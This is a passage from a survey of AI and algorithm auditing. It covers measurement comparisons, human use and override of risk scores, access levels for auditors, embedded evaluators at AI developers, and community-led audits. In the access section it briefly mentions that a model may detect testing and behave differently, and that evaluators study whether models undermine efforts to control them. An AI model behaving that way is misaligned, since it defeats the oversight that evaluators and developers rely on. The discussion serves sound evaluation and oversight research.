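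Because of the history of motion capture, the auditors tested whether the results varied with body size and sex. They also tested whether the results varied over time. They recruited 24 people, 13 women and 11 men, and measured 12 of them again about a month later. In each session, they first measured the participant by hand, using a protocol from a US health survey. They then attached 41 markers and recorded the participant standing with arms outstretched and performing everyday movements. The analysis used the standing pose and covered standing and sitting height, wingspan, shoulder width, and the lengths of the upper arm and upper leg.

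### How the comparison works

The auditors started from the Bland-Altman method, which medical researchers commonly use to compare two instruments. For each person, the analyst calculates the average of the two readings and the difference between them. The mean of the differences shows how far one instrument reads above or below the other on average. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them should lie within 1.96 standard deviations of that mean.

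A regression then shows whether the difference depends on anything. The auditors' fullest model for comparing the instruments was:

difference = a + b₁ × average + b₂ × session + b₃ × BMI + b₄ × weight + b₅ × sex

- The difference is one instrument's reading minus the other's, for the same person, body part and session.
- The constant a is the part of the difference that does not vary with anything else in the model.
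- The average of the two readings stands in for the true size. If one instrument reads 2 cm short for everyone, b₁ is zero. If it reads 2% short, the gap is 3 cm for someone 150 cm tall and 3.8 cm for someone 190 cm tall, so b₁ is not zero.
- The session term shows whether the gap changed between the first and second visits.
- Body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by the square of height, and weight show whether the gap depends on build.
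- The last term shows whether it depends on sex.

The auditors added these terms one at a time. To test motion capture against itself, they used a similar model of the difference between a person's two sessions. They called a relationship reliable if no coefficient differed significantly from zero after they corrected for multiple tests.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| H0: motion capture gives the same person stable measurements over time | Held, except that the change in wingspan and shoulder width between sessions increased with their size |
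| H1: the gap between tape and motion capture does not depend on body size | Held, except for shoulder width and standing height |
| H2: the gap does not depend on sex | Held |
| H3: the gap does not depend on the session | Held |

The gap in shoulder width was larger for people with narrower shoulders, regardless of the other terms in the model. The gap in standing height was larger for taller people. At a given height, it grew with BMI, and after controlling for height and BMI, it shrank with weight.

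### What the two exceptions mean

For each exception, Harvey and colleagues consider how either the manual measurement or the motion capture software could be wrong. For shoulders, the tape readings may depend too much on posture, or the software may have trouble with narrow shoulders. For height, the manual protocol may be less accurate over long distances, or the software may be less accurate for tall people with a high BMI, who were rare in the data behind it.

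The shoulder result is the stronger of the two, but it has another possible explanation. Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Bland-Altman method should not be used ...* that the method assumes equally precise instruments. The slope for shoulder width was about −1.2, which implies that one instrument's readings varied much more from person to person than the other's. That could happen if inexperienced measurers produced scattered tape readings, or if the body model gave everyone similar shoulder widths.

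The height result is probably an artefact. The gap showed no significant relationship with height until the model included both BMI and weight, which together determine the height used to calculate BMI. If that height was the tape reading, as seems likely, the model effectively contained both the tape reading and the average of the two instruments, which together determine the difference between them. At the participants' median height and weight, this would produce coefficients for average height, BMI and weight in the proportions 1 : 3.5 : −1.2. The published coefficients of 0.72, 2.57 and −0.91 are in the proportions 1 : 3.6 : −1.3.

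The two instruments also measured slightly different things. The tape measured height from the floor to the top of the head, while the auditors calculated the motion-capture height from the head and feet of the inferred skeleton. Some of the gap could therefore exist even if both instruments were perfectly accurate.

The hypotheses that held also deserve caution. With only 24 participants, a real effect could easily fail to reach significance. A constant gap of any size would also pass the test, and random error makes a hypothesis more likely to pass because it hides patterns. The test also found no difference by sex, but one male researcher measured most of the men by hand and one female researcher measured most of the women, so a difference between the researchers could have cancelled out a difference between the sexes.

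### From games to rehabilitation

In a creative studio, an error in shoulder width may produce a character who looks slightly wrong, or leave some people feeling that games don't represent bodies like theirs. But motion capture is also used outside studios. Microsoft sold its Kinect sensor as a video game controller, and because it was cheap and small, developers soon used it for health monitoring and rehabilitation at home. *The Measured Body* (Sloane, Jacobs and Moss, 2025) describes motion capture in workplaces and public transport, and research on detecting potential violence from the way pedestrians move.

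The same error matters more in these settings. A therapist tracking a patient's recovery compares readings taken weeks apart, so a change between sessions that no animator would notice could look like progress or a relapse. Software that estimates the load on a knee needs the dimensions of the leg, and a wrong estimate could lead to a wrong judgement about injury risk. An animator can also accept a result because it looks right, which is not good enough for a diagnosis.

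Developers do not always revalidate a technology for its new use. The 2024 review describes a low-cost device for stroke rehabilitation in Ethiopia that its developers tested against a camera system in San Francisco. They reported that 30 of their 31 subjects were right-handed but did not report the subjects' race. Developers of fall detectors often test them on healthy actors who imitate an unsteady walk.

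The NYU results suggest that an auditor of a medical motion capture system should first check how well it handles narrow shoulders and larger bodies. They can't show whether motion capture is safe for patients. The history of the technology is better evidence for the concern about larger bodies than the height result, which is doubtful.

### The limits of symmetry

Harvey and colleagues call their results exploratory and caution against treating them as a verdict on either instrument. Most participants had a BMI in the "normal" range and none used a mobility aid, so the audit provides little evidence about the people for whom the system seems most likely to fail. The auditors were also novices at both tasks. They had no training in measuring bodies by hand, and they expected to place the markers less accurately than professionals would, although an experienced member of staff checked the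 markers periodically. The results therefore depend on the auditors' skill as well as the system's accuracy, which is a problem for a method that is supposed to reproduce real use. Having the studio's own staff attach the markers would have reduced this problem.

The auditors did not apply symmetry consistently, either. They tested whether motion capture gave stable results across sessions, but none of the four hypotheses covers whether the tape's results were stable.

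Even a perfectly symmetrical comparison of two instruments could not show which one was wrong, because the gap between their readings would be the same either way. Finding out takes further evidence. Taffé and colleagues recommend repeated measurements with at least one instrument, which would show how much its readings scatter. An auditor could also measure a dummy with limbs of known length, although a rigid dummy has no soft tissue to shift the markers. X-rays show the bones, but experts can still disagree about where a landmark lies.

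Treating two measurements as equals can also mislead when one is better. Taffé and colleagues reanalysed a test that compared a smartphone app, which estimates the calories in a meal from a photograph, with a dietician who weighed the food on precise scales. The app appeared to have almost no bias under the Bland-Altman method, which gives both measurements equal standing. When the researchers treated the dietician's figures as correct, they found that the app overestimated the calories in small meals and underestimated those in large ones. An auditor should therefore have a reason to doubt both measurements before treating them as equals. Otherwise a vendor could answer any unwelcome finding by casting doubt on the auditor's instrument.

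Leaving the ground truth less explicit also weakens accountability. Harvey and colleagues identify no disparity that the motion-capture provider must fix, and they accept that a confirmatory audit may need a more explicit ground truth. Their audit shows where to investigate, but a regulator could not base enforcement on it.

Disputes about values need a different approach, because better measurement cannot reveal a correct answer. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) compares a language model's answers with the spread of answers that people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey. On whether respondents would object to homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. The comparison shows whose views the model's answers resemble without treating any country's answers as correct. A regulator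 that needs a pass mark would still have to choose and justify one.

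## Measuring how people use and respond to a system

An auditor can decide which outputs are correct, confirm that a system produces them, and still misjudge its effects. People may ignore the outputs, override them, trust them too much, or gradually change their behaviour in response.

### What an auditor can count

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | Decisions in which someone consulted the output ÷ decisions in which it was available | Whether the output made any difference |
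| Override rate | Decisions that went against the output ÷ decisions in which someone saw it | Which way people overrode it, and for whom |
| Effect of access | Results with the tool − results without it | Why the results differ |
| Harmful switching rate | Correct first judgements that people dropped after wrong advice ÷ all correct first judgements followed by wrong advice | Errors that people made before seeing any advice |

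An auditor can repeat any of these measurements at intervals to see whether behaviour changes. Evidence about the effect of access to a tool is most convincing when access is assigned at random, because offices that choose to adopt the tool may differ from those that don't.

The last measure tests for automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, explains that counting only the cases where people abandoned a correct judgement separates automation bias from other errors. It cites a meta-analysis in which faulty clinical software made a wrong judgement 26% more likely.

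The bias also depends on working conditions. The safety report describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An audit in a quiet test room may therefore underestimate the problem in a busy office.

### Judges who ignored a risk tool

In July 2020, Pennsylvania's criminal courts introduced a points system for estimating a defendant's risk of reconviction within three years of leaving prison. Judges do not see the score. If the score is low or high, the sentencing form says "Additional Information", which is a prompt for the judge to order a background report. The report may help identify candidates for alternative sentences.

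Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University audited the tool's accuracy and fairness in 2019. They projected that judges would order reports at more consistent rates across counties, but assumed that every judge would follow the prompts.

For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges and found that only two regularly consulted the tool. Neither could recall a case in which it had affected whether they ordered a report. The state sentencing commission's figures showed no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports.

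Judges had settled habits about ordering reports, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful. Several didn't know where the prompt appeared on the form. After years of public criticism, the commission had hidden the risk score from judges, which left them little to use. An accuracy audit could not have uncovered any of these reasons for low use. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, but they probably knew more about such tools than most judges, so use across the state may be even rarer.

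### Child-welfare workers who overrode a score

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions up to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis after the county supplied corrected data.

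| Share of children selected for investigation | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data: score alone | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Original data: workers with the score | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Original data: workers before the score | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Corrected data: score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Corrected data: workers with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
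| Corrected data: workers before the score | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

In both versions, following the score alone would have produced a gap more than twice as large as the one workers produced, but nobody adopted that policy. In the corrected data, the gap in actual decisions barely changed after the score was introduced, going from 7.8 points to 7.1. The workers seem to have kept the score from widening the gap, but they did not close it.

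The overall override rate would have hidden how they did this. In the original data, workers departed from the 15-point rule for about 35% of Black children and 37% of white children. However, they declined to investigate 22.3% of Black children against the rule, compared with 17.6% of white children. They also added 13.1% of Black children whom the rule would have left out, compared with about 19.5% of white children. (The paper gives this last figure as 29.5%, which its own totals rule out.)

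Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 staff in July 2021 to find out why they disagreed with the score. Workers said it neglected the current allegation and tended to be high for families who used many public services. One child scored 20 while already in custody, so an investigation would have been pointless. Some workers deliberately took account of racial bias in who gets reported, but one supervisor called the smaller racial gap "not the intention, just the outcome". These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place about three years after the decisions.

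The corrected data reversed one result. The score alone had at first appeared more accurate than the workers (51.0% to 46.5%), but with the corrected data it was less accurate (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can tell from the data which is better, because their test of accuracy relied on later foster placements and repeat reports, and the decision to investigate can affect both.

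### What random assignment adds

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar score in another county, with a sample of 4,681. Workers consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions for which they had it. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases went to teams with access to the score, even though the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

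Teams with access to the score did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, but the workers' notes suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. An auditor who looked only for agreement with the score might have concluded that it had no effect.

In Douglas County, Colorado, a similar tool made little difference to decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports, some of them with access to the score, and found only two decisions that changed because of it. Workers opened the score after discussing the case, dismissed middling scores as uninformative, and explained away scores that contradicted them. High adoption in one agency is therefore weak evidence that another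 will use a similar tool in the same way.

### Physicians with a language model

These risk scores come from older systems that give people a single number or a short prompt. A language model answers in fluent prose, which people may find harder to disregard.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports 736 answers from 46 physicians, who judged cases with and without a language model. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. Beneficial changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one, which implies that physicians corrected about 110 answers and changed about 23 from right to wrong.

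Physicians adopted the model's correct advice 64.3% of the time when their own answer was wrong. When they were right and the model was wrong, they resisted its advice 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%), so they switched to a wrong answer in about 35% of those cases. That estimate is imprecise, but it shows that physicians can often over-rely on a model even when the average gain is large. If the model made more mistakes, the same habits could cause a net loss.

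*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether language models can predict how users will react to a personalised research assistant, which could save auditors money. Four automated judges tried to predict which outputs users had liked, and none did better than always guessing the most common answer.

### Swapping people's advertisements

Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Audits*, wanted to know whether targeted advertising works because it suits people or because they get used to it. They use "sociotechnical audit" in a narrower sense than usual, for a test of an algorithm combined with an experiment on its users. They built a browser extension called Intervenr, which includes an ad blocker that can also insert advertisements, and ran the audit over two weeks:

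1. They recruited American desktop users of Google Chrome. Of 402 people who set up the extension, 244 finished.
2. They paired participants at random.
3. In the first week, the extension recorded each person's advertisements, views and clicks without changing anything.
4. Participants then rated samples of advertisements for interest and for how well they felt represented, on scales from 1 to 7, and said which ones they remembered.
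5. In the second week, the extension replaced each advertisement with one from the partner's collection.
6. Participants completed a similar survey.

| | Week 1: own advertisements | Week 2: partner's advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 3.89 | 2.74 |
| Feeling of representation | 4.10 | 2.77 |
| Seen advertisements correctly recognised | 40.9% | 43.0% |

Targeting clearly mattered, although even people's own advertisements scored close to neutral. The order of the weeks can't fully explain the difference, because participants already preferred their own advertisements in the first survey, before the swap began.

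Lam and colleagues also compared ratings of individual advertisements between the two surveys. After a week of exposure, people's interest in their partner's advertisements had risen by 16.9%, and their feeling of being represented by them had risen by 17.7%. For people's own advertisements, the changes were −1.6% and +2.0%. The researchers infer that much of the benefit of targeting may come from familiarity, which would weaken the case for collecting so much personal data.

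This second finding is less certain. In the main statistical models, the change between weeks was significant for recognition but not for interest or representation. Lam and colleagues equate the increases with more than one point on the scale, but 16.9% of a rating near 3 is about half a point. The study also had no control group that kept its own advertisements for both weeks.

The design can still show how people would respond to a different system, which a test of the algorithm alone cannot. Auditors often use automated accounts, as *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) explains, and these can reveal which advertisements a platform sends to which kinds of user. But an automated account has no interest in a product and can't grow used to it. Because Lam and colleagues changed what real people saw, they could measure these responses and see who might lose from the change. Interest fell by 1.34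 points among women and 0.93 among men.

### Answers that depend on the user

A chatbot can also adapt to its user, so a test from a fresh account may not show the answers people actually get. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts. They compared the answers with those the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave without any user history.

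When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without a user's history and 35% of the time in users' accounts. Answers to two medical benchmark questions also varied more in users' accounts. However, the researchers deliberately chose questions with unstable answers, and a chat product may differ from direct access to a model in ways other than the user's history.

A second test better isolated the effect of user history. The researchers simulated ten users of each kind by placing old conversations or user profiles before 514 benchmark questions. Scores varied by an amount comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. For Gemini, every simulated user's score was lower than any score without a history. Both models are now old, but a pass mark still means little unless the audit specifies whose account it applies to.

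### Consent, cost and time

Participants in the advertising audit consented and could delete their records or leave, but people whom a public agency scores rarely have that choice. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, families whom the agency did not investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them. Workers kept full control of every decision, and the trial could not legally or practically include a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Being observed can also influence staff. In Douglas County, workers remarked during a recorded meeting that researchers were watching them.

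Lam and colleagues paid participants $10 for each of three stages, or about $7,300 for the 244 who finished, plus recruitment and software costs. Other studies can spread the software cost by reusing Intervenr, as a study of web search now does. Wang and colleagues used only 13 prompts because people abandoned longer surveys, and they could not afford to run the full benchmark in real accounts. They recommend simulated users as a cheaper substitute, but researchers must first check against real users whether the simulation is realistic. In their recommendation tests, simulated histories produced too little variety and simulated profiles tended to produce too much.

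Two weeks is also a short time to study a habit, and Lam and colleagues suggest four or more. Staff turnover can change how an agency uses a tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced child-welfare workers followed risk scores more closely than colleagues who had made decisions before the tool arrived. As those senior workers leave, an agency's override rate could fall without any change to the software, so an audit from the first year may not describe how staff use the tool in the fifth.

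### When a human is in the loop

Human discretion doesn't reliably correct a model's faults, although a provider could use the Allegheny results to defend a poor model on the grounds that a person makes the final decision. Pruss describes a bail tool in Kentucky that increased racial disparities because judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score.

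Adding a person does not always improve on the model. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises clinical trials in which physicians with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. Grimon and Mills, by contrast, estimate that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone. Whether human oversight helps therefore needs to be measured in each setting.

An auditor can keep good staff from hiding a bad model by reporting results for the model alone, for people alone, and for the two together. In Allegheny's corrected data, the racial gap was 17.9 points for the model alone, 7.8 for people alone, and 7.1 for the two together. Reporting all three would let the county take credit for the combined result while the tool's developers would still have to explain the model's 17.9-point gap.

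## Who audits, what they may see, and what follows

Researchers could compare Allegheny County's risk score with its workers' decisions because the county shared its records. An auditor without the county's help would have had far less evidence. What an audit can find, and whether anyone acts on it, depends partly on who conducts it and what the audited organisation lets them see.

### Kinds of auditor

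*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) surveys 341 academic papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022, along with examples of work by law firms, consultancies, journalists, civil society groups and government bodies. Most of the comparison below follows that survey. It did not cover public audit offices, which check how government departments spend money and run programmes, so the row for those offices gives only their usual powers.

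| Auditor | Access | Independence | Main skills | Power to force change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Documents, tests and interviews, sometimes by legal right | Separate from companies, less so from other parts of the state | Law, checking procedures | Fines and orders, where the law allows them |
| Public audit offices | Government records, usually by legal right | Separate from the departments they examine | Finance, management | Usually only recommendations |
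| Audit and consulting firms | Whatever the client agrees to | The client usually chooses and pays them | Document review, testing against set criteria | None without the client's cooperation |
| Academics | Mostly public outputs and datasets | Varies, as some work with the companies they study | Statistics, experiments | Publicity |
| Journalists | Public outputs, interviews, data that readers donate | No contract with the company | Investigation, data collection | Publicity, which may prompt regulators to act |
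| Civil society groups | Public records, testimony, tests of devices | No contract with the company, but often a cause to advance | Interviews, advocacy, litigation | Lawsuits and campaigns |

Some law firms advise the companies that run AI systems, while others, such as the British nonprofit Foxglove, represent people those systems have harmed.

Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, classify auditors by their contracts with the company being audited. First-party auditors are the company's own staff, second-party auditors are firms it hires, and third-party auditors have no contract with it. Hartmann and colleagues warn that second-party audits risk "audit washing", in which an auditor who wants to keep a client gives a system more credibility than it deserves.

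HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set the scope itself. Critics later accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings. The company did stop analysing applicants' faces, but Birhane and colleagues note that it announced this only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

Auditors without a contract can choose their own targets and publish what they like, but they get little information, and companies may ignore them, attack their methods or retaliate. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) want regulators to approve auditors and make them disclose their financial relationships. Disclosure would help readers judge a hired auditor's report but would not stop the client from setting a narrow scope.

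### What audits have changed

Birhane and colleagues conclude from documented cases that only some audits lead to the accountability the auditors wanted. They do not calculate a success rate.

Organizations other than universities have had the clearest successes in auditing. Investigations by the news outlets ProPublica and The Markup helped prompt a settlement with the US Justice Department that required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against an algorithm's cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities. Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The British government dropped a visa-sorting algorithm and another that graded school-leavers after legal challenges by Foxglove, although pupils had also protested against the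 grades.

The effects of an academic audit are often unclear at publication. Some audits have an effect, as when Buolamwini and Gebru's findings led companies to improve their face-analysis software. But many academics don't seem to aim for an effect. The word "accountability" appears in only 14% of the abstracts of audits of products, models and algorithms. It appears in a third of the abstracts of "ecosystem audits", which also examine the people and institutions around a system, but there were only 15 of these.

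Birhane and colleagues rate journalists' audits as the most effective. This ranking is weak evidence, because they examined two of the most prominent outlets, and investigations that changed nothing are less likely to become well known. Their explanation for why some audits are more effective than others is more useful. Audits tend to work better when auditors name a specific target, make a specific demand and work to publicise the results. A sociotechnical audit that finds several parties at fault may therefore need a separate demand for each.

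### Levels of access

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and observe its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's inner workings. Neither includes the organisation's documents, staff or deployment data, which make up a further kind of access. For a résumé screener, the three would answer different questions:

| What the auditor can reach | Questions it can answer | What stays hidden |
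|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Do identical résumés get different ranks under different names? | Why the ranks differ and what recruiters do with them |
| The model | Which parts of a résumé influence the rank? | Whether recruiters follow the rank |
| Documents, staff and deployment data | Who chose the goal? Which applicants do recruiters reject against the program's advice? | Whatever the organisation failed to record or staff won't discuss |

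*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence about the actual system. It also lets auditors invent new inputs, repeat tests easily and use the same method on any type of model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more access. The two positions are compatible, because the minimum for an informative audit may not be enough for a rigorous one.

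*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* goes too far in calling black-box results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. Wang, Ho and Koyejo got different answers from people's own chatbot accounts than from the same models without a user history. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

More technical access doesn't always help with sociotechnical questions. Pruss learned from interviews with Pennsylvania's judges that they ignored their risk tool, and she could not have learned this from white-box access. But in Barcelona, access to the vendor's matching logic could have helped separate the platform's effect from the analysts'.

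Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case about companies that develop large AI models. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures. An outsider who tests only the finished model can't tell whether the company monitors all its internal uses of that model or how it responds to a warning. Such a test also comes too late to catch problems that arise during development.

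Few outsiders have a legal right to this information. Hartmann and colleagues point out that EU law gives approved researchers access to data from the largest online platforms, but that the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no equivalent right for AI systems. They want third parties to be able to audit at least high-risk systems, with access to the data and the model.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

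In late 2026, two leading AI developers voluntarily gave some outside evaluators much more access. The change is clearest for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Earlier that year, in June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol remotely under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the results before publication.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Dmytro Syzov's report for InternetUA (2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed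 in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each has a limited task:

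- Six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine efforts to control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" and a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

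OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that it fell short of the pledge, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

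Limits on publication can matter even when the auditor has seen a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, a broader right than the one in the October terms. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. METR disclosed the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

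Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this trust. A month before the access began, Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Such ties are harder to regulate than equity in Anthropic or financial dependence on it, both of which Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out.

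The October terms address part of this criticism, since METR can now publish without permission and complain about redactions, but they do not address the point about authority. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. By Hartmann and colleagues' definition, an evaluator that works under an agreement with the developer is not a third-party auditor, even if the developer does not pay it.

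These arrangements also cover only part of what a sociotechnical audit needs. Evaluators inside a developer can study its training, monitoring and internal use of models, but they won't see how a hospital or a welfare office uses the product, because those records and staff are not at the developer.

### How affected people take part

Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) explain in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that researchers and communities often worked together on auditing's early field experiments on discrimination, but that the practice gradually moved away from these origins.

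People affected by a system can have very little or substantial influence over its audit. Auditors may ask for their opinions or collect their data but make every decision themselves. With more influence, affected people help choose which harms to investigate, or judge whether the results are acceptable. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that they should also be able to influence a system's goal before deployment. The EU's assessment of effects on fundamental rights encourages their participation only "where appropriate", but Ragnedda and Ruiu want it to be mandatory for important public uses.

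Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, in *Community-led AI Audits*, describe a method that the Eticas Foundation developed for auditing systems from outside. It has nine steps:

1. Choose a system, after listening to the people it affects.
2. Study the setting and possible harms through interviews and research.
3. Map everyone involved, including people who never use the system but whom it judges.
4. Check what data the auditors can legally obtain.
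5. Form alliances with communities and civil society groups.
6. Agree on the questions, method and timetable.
7. Collect data with participants' informed consent.
8. Analyse the data, with the community leading where it knows more.
9. Agree on remedies and recommendations.

Communities can sometimes obtain data that auditors can't. Under EU data protection law, people may request copies of the personal data a company holds about them and donate these copies to an audit.

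In Catalonia, Eticas audited RisCanvi, which estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Iridia, a prisoners' rights group, helped design the audit, found people to interview and conducted the interviews. The auditors learned that prisoners knew little about the system and that prison workers didn't feel able to contradict its estimates, neither of which statistical tests alone would have shown.

Another audit examined Azul, which Zurich Insurance used in Spain to price life insurance by estimating people's age, smoking status and body mass index from their faces. An organisation for people with Down syndrome recruited participants who trusted it. For an audit of ride-hailing prices that was still unfinished in January 2025, a Roma organisation supplied the locations of settlements missing from official records.

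These partners made the audits possible, but "community-led" overstates their reported role. In the accounts of the three cases, they mainly contribute contacts, interviews and data. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues don't describe any partner choosing the harm to investigate or judging the results. The accounts come from people connected with Eticas and don't cover whether the audits changed the systems.

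### A test of community auditors

In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested whether people without technical training can judge public-sector AI. They recruited 110 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Participants watched a video about bias and answered two questions on it, then studied an example in which a fictional social worker assessed a hiring program.

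Each participant read descriptions of up to three of 13 systems based on real government uses of AI. For each one, they considered what the system might overlook, how risky a mistake would be, which groups it might harm and which group its designers should protect first. The researchers compared the answers with their own severity ratings and lists of vulnerable groups.

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave immigration fraud detection an average risk of 4.33 and a system for optimising renewable energy 3.20. Their ratings rose by only 0.14 points for each point of severity assigned by the researchers, which would be a difference of about half a point between the least and most severe cases.

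In 81.5% of cases, participants named at least one group the researchers expected, but on average they named only about half of the expected groups. They recognised race and national origin as relevant at least 86% of the time, compared with 50% for gender, 43% for age and 29% for parental status. A panel like this could therefore miss disadvantages that older people or mothers face in recruitment. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving community auditors a checklist of groups.

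The "expert" answers came from the researchers themselves, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the participants were wrong. Eric's example may also have drawn the participants' attention to social inequality. Nobody examined a working system or compared its outputs with nominal ones, so the exercise was closer to an impact assessment than to an audit.

### Representation, pay and authority

The panel in a community audit may not represent the people affected. Jackson and colleagues' participants were mostly young and educated, and the method excluded anyone without internet access or English. Most had no personal stake in the systems they judged. The researchers say they were testing what citizens can do, not seeking a verdict on any system. They also found no significant link between participants' risk ratings and their age, gender, income or minority status, but with only 110 participants,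 the study could have missed a real one. Recruiting through organisations such as Iridia reaches people with more at stake, but the organisation's priorities may differ from theirs.

Participation also takes work, and the Eticas method includes no step for paying the people and organisations that do it. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues themselves criticise schemes that leave individual users to find faults in AI systems, because users may lack the technical knowledge to build a case. Professional auditors can take over the technical work, but the interviews, recruitment and data donations remain. The simplest answer is to pay for this work, as Lam and colleagues did in their advertising audit. The money should come from someone other than the audited company, or the participants would face the same pressures as a hired firm.

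The lack of authority is harder to fix, because a company can listen to a panel and change nothing. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues advise auditors and communities to decide at the start how they will use the results, for example to bring a lawsuit or campaign for a new policy. Several of the successes that Birhane and colleagues found came from groups that could go to court, which supports this advice. The advice is less useful to communities without lawyers, which would benefit more from a legal right to take part before deployment.

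### Audit cards

Readers can only allow for an auditor's limited access or conflicts of interest if the auditor reports them. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard form for doing so, either as a separate document or as part of an existing report. It has six headings, under which auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol might produce these entries:

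| Heading | Example |
|---|---|
| Who audited | METR, a nonprofit evaluator |
| What they evaluated | The final model and a "railfree" version |
| How | A set of software tasks |
| Access and resources | Remote queries, the model's raw reasoning and written answers from OpenAI |
| Integrity, including selection, payment and conflicts | A standard non-disclosure agreement |
| Review and communication | OpenAI's communications and legal staff approved the text |

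From the last three rows, a reader can see that the evaluators worked remotely and couldn't publish without the company's consent.

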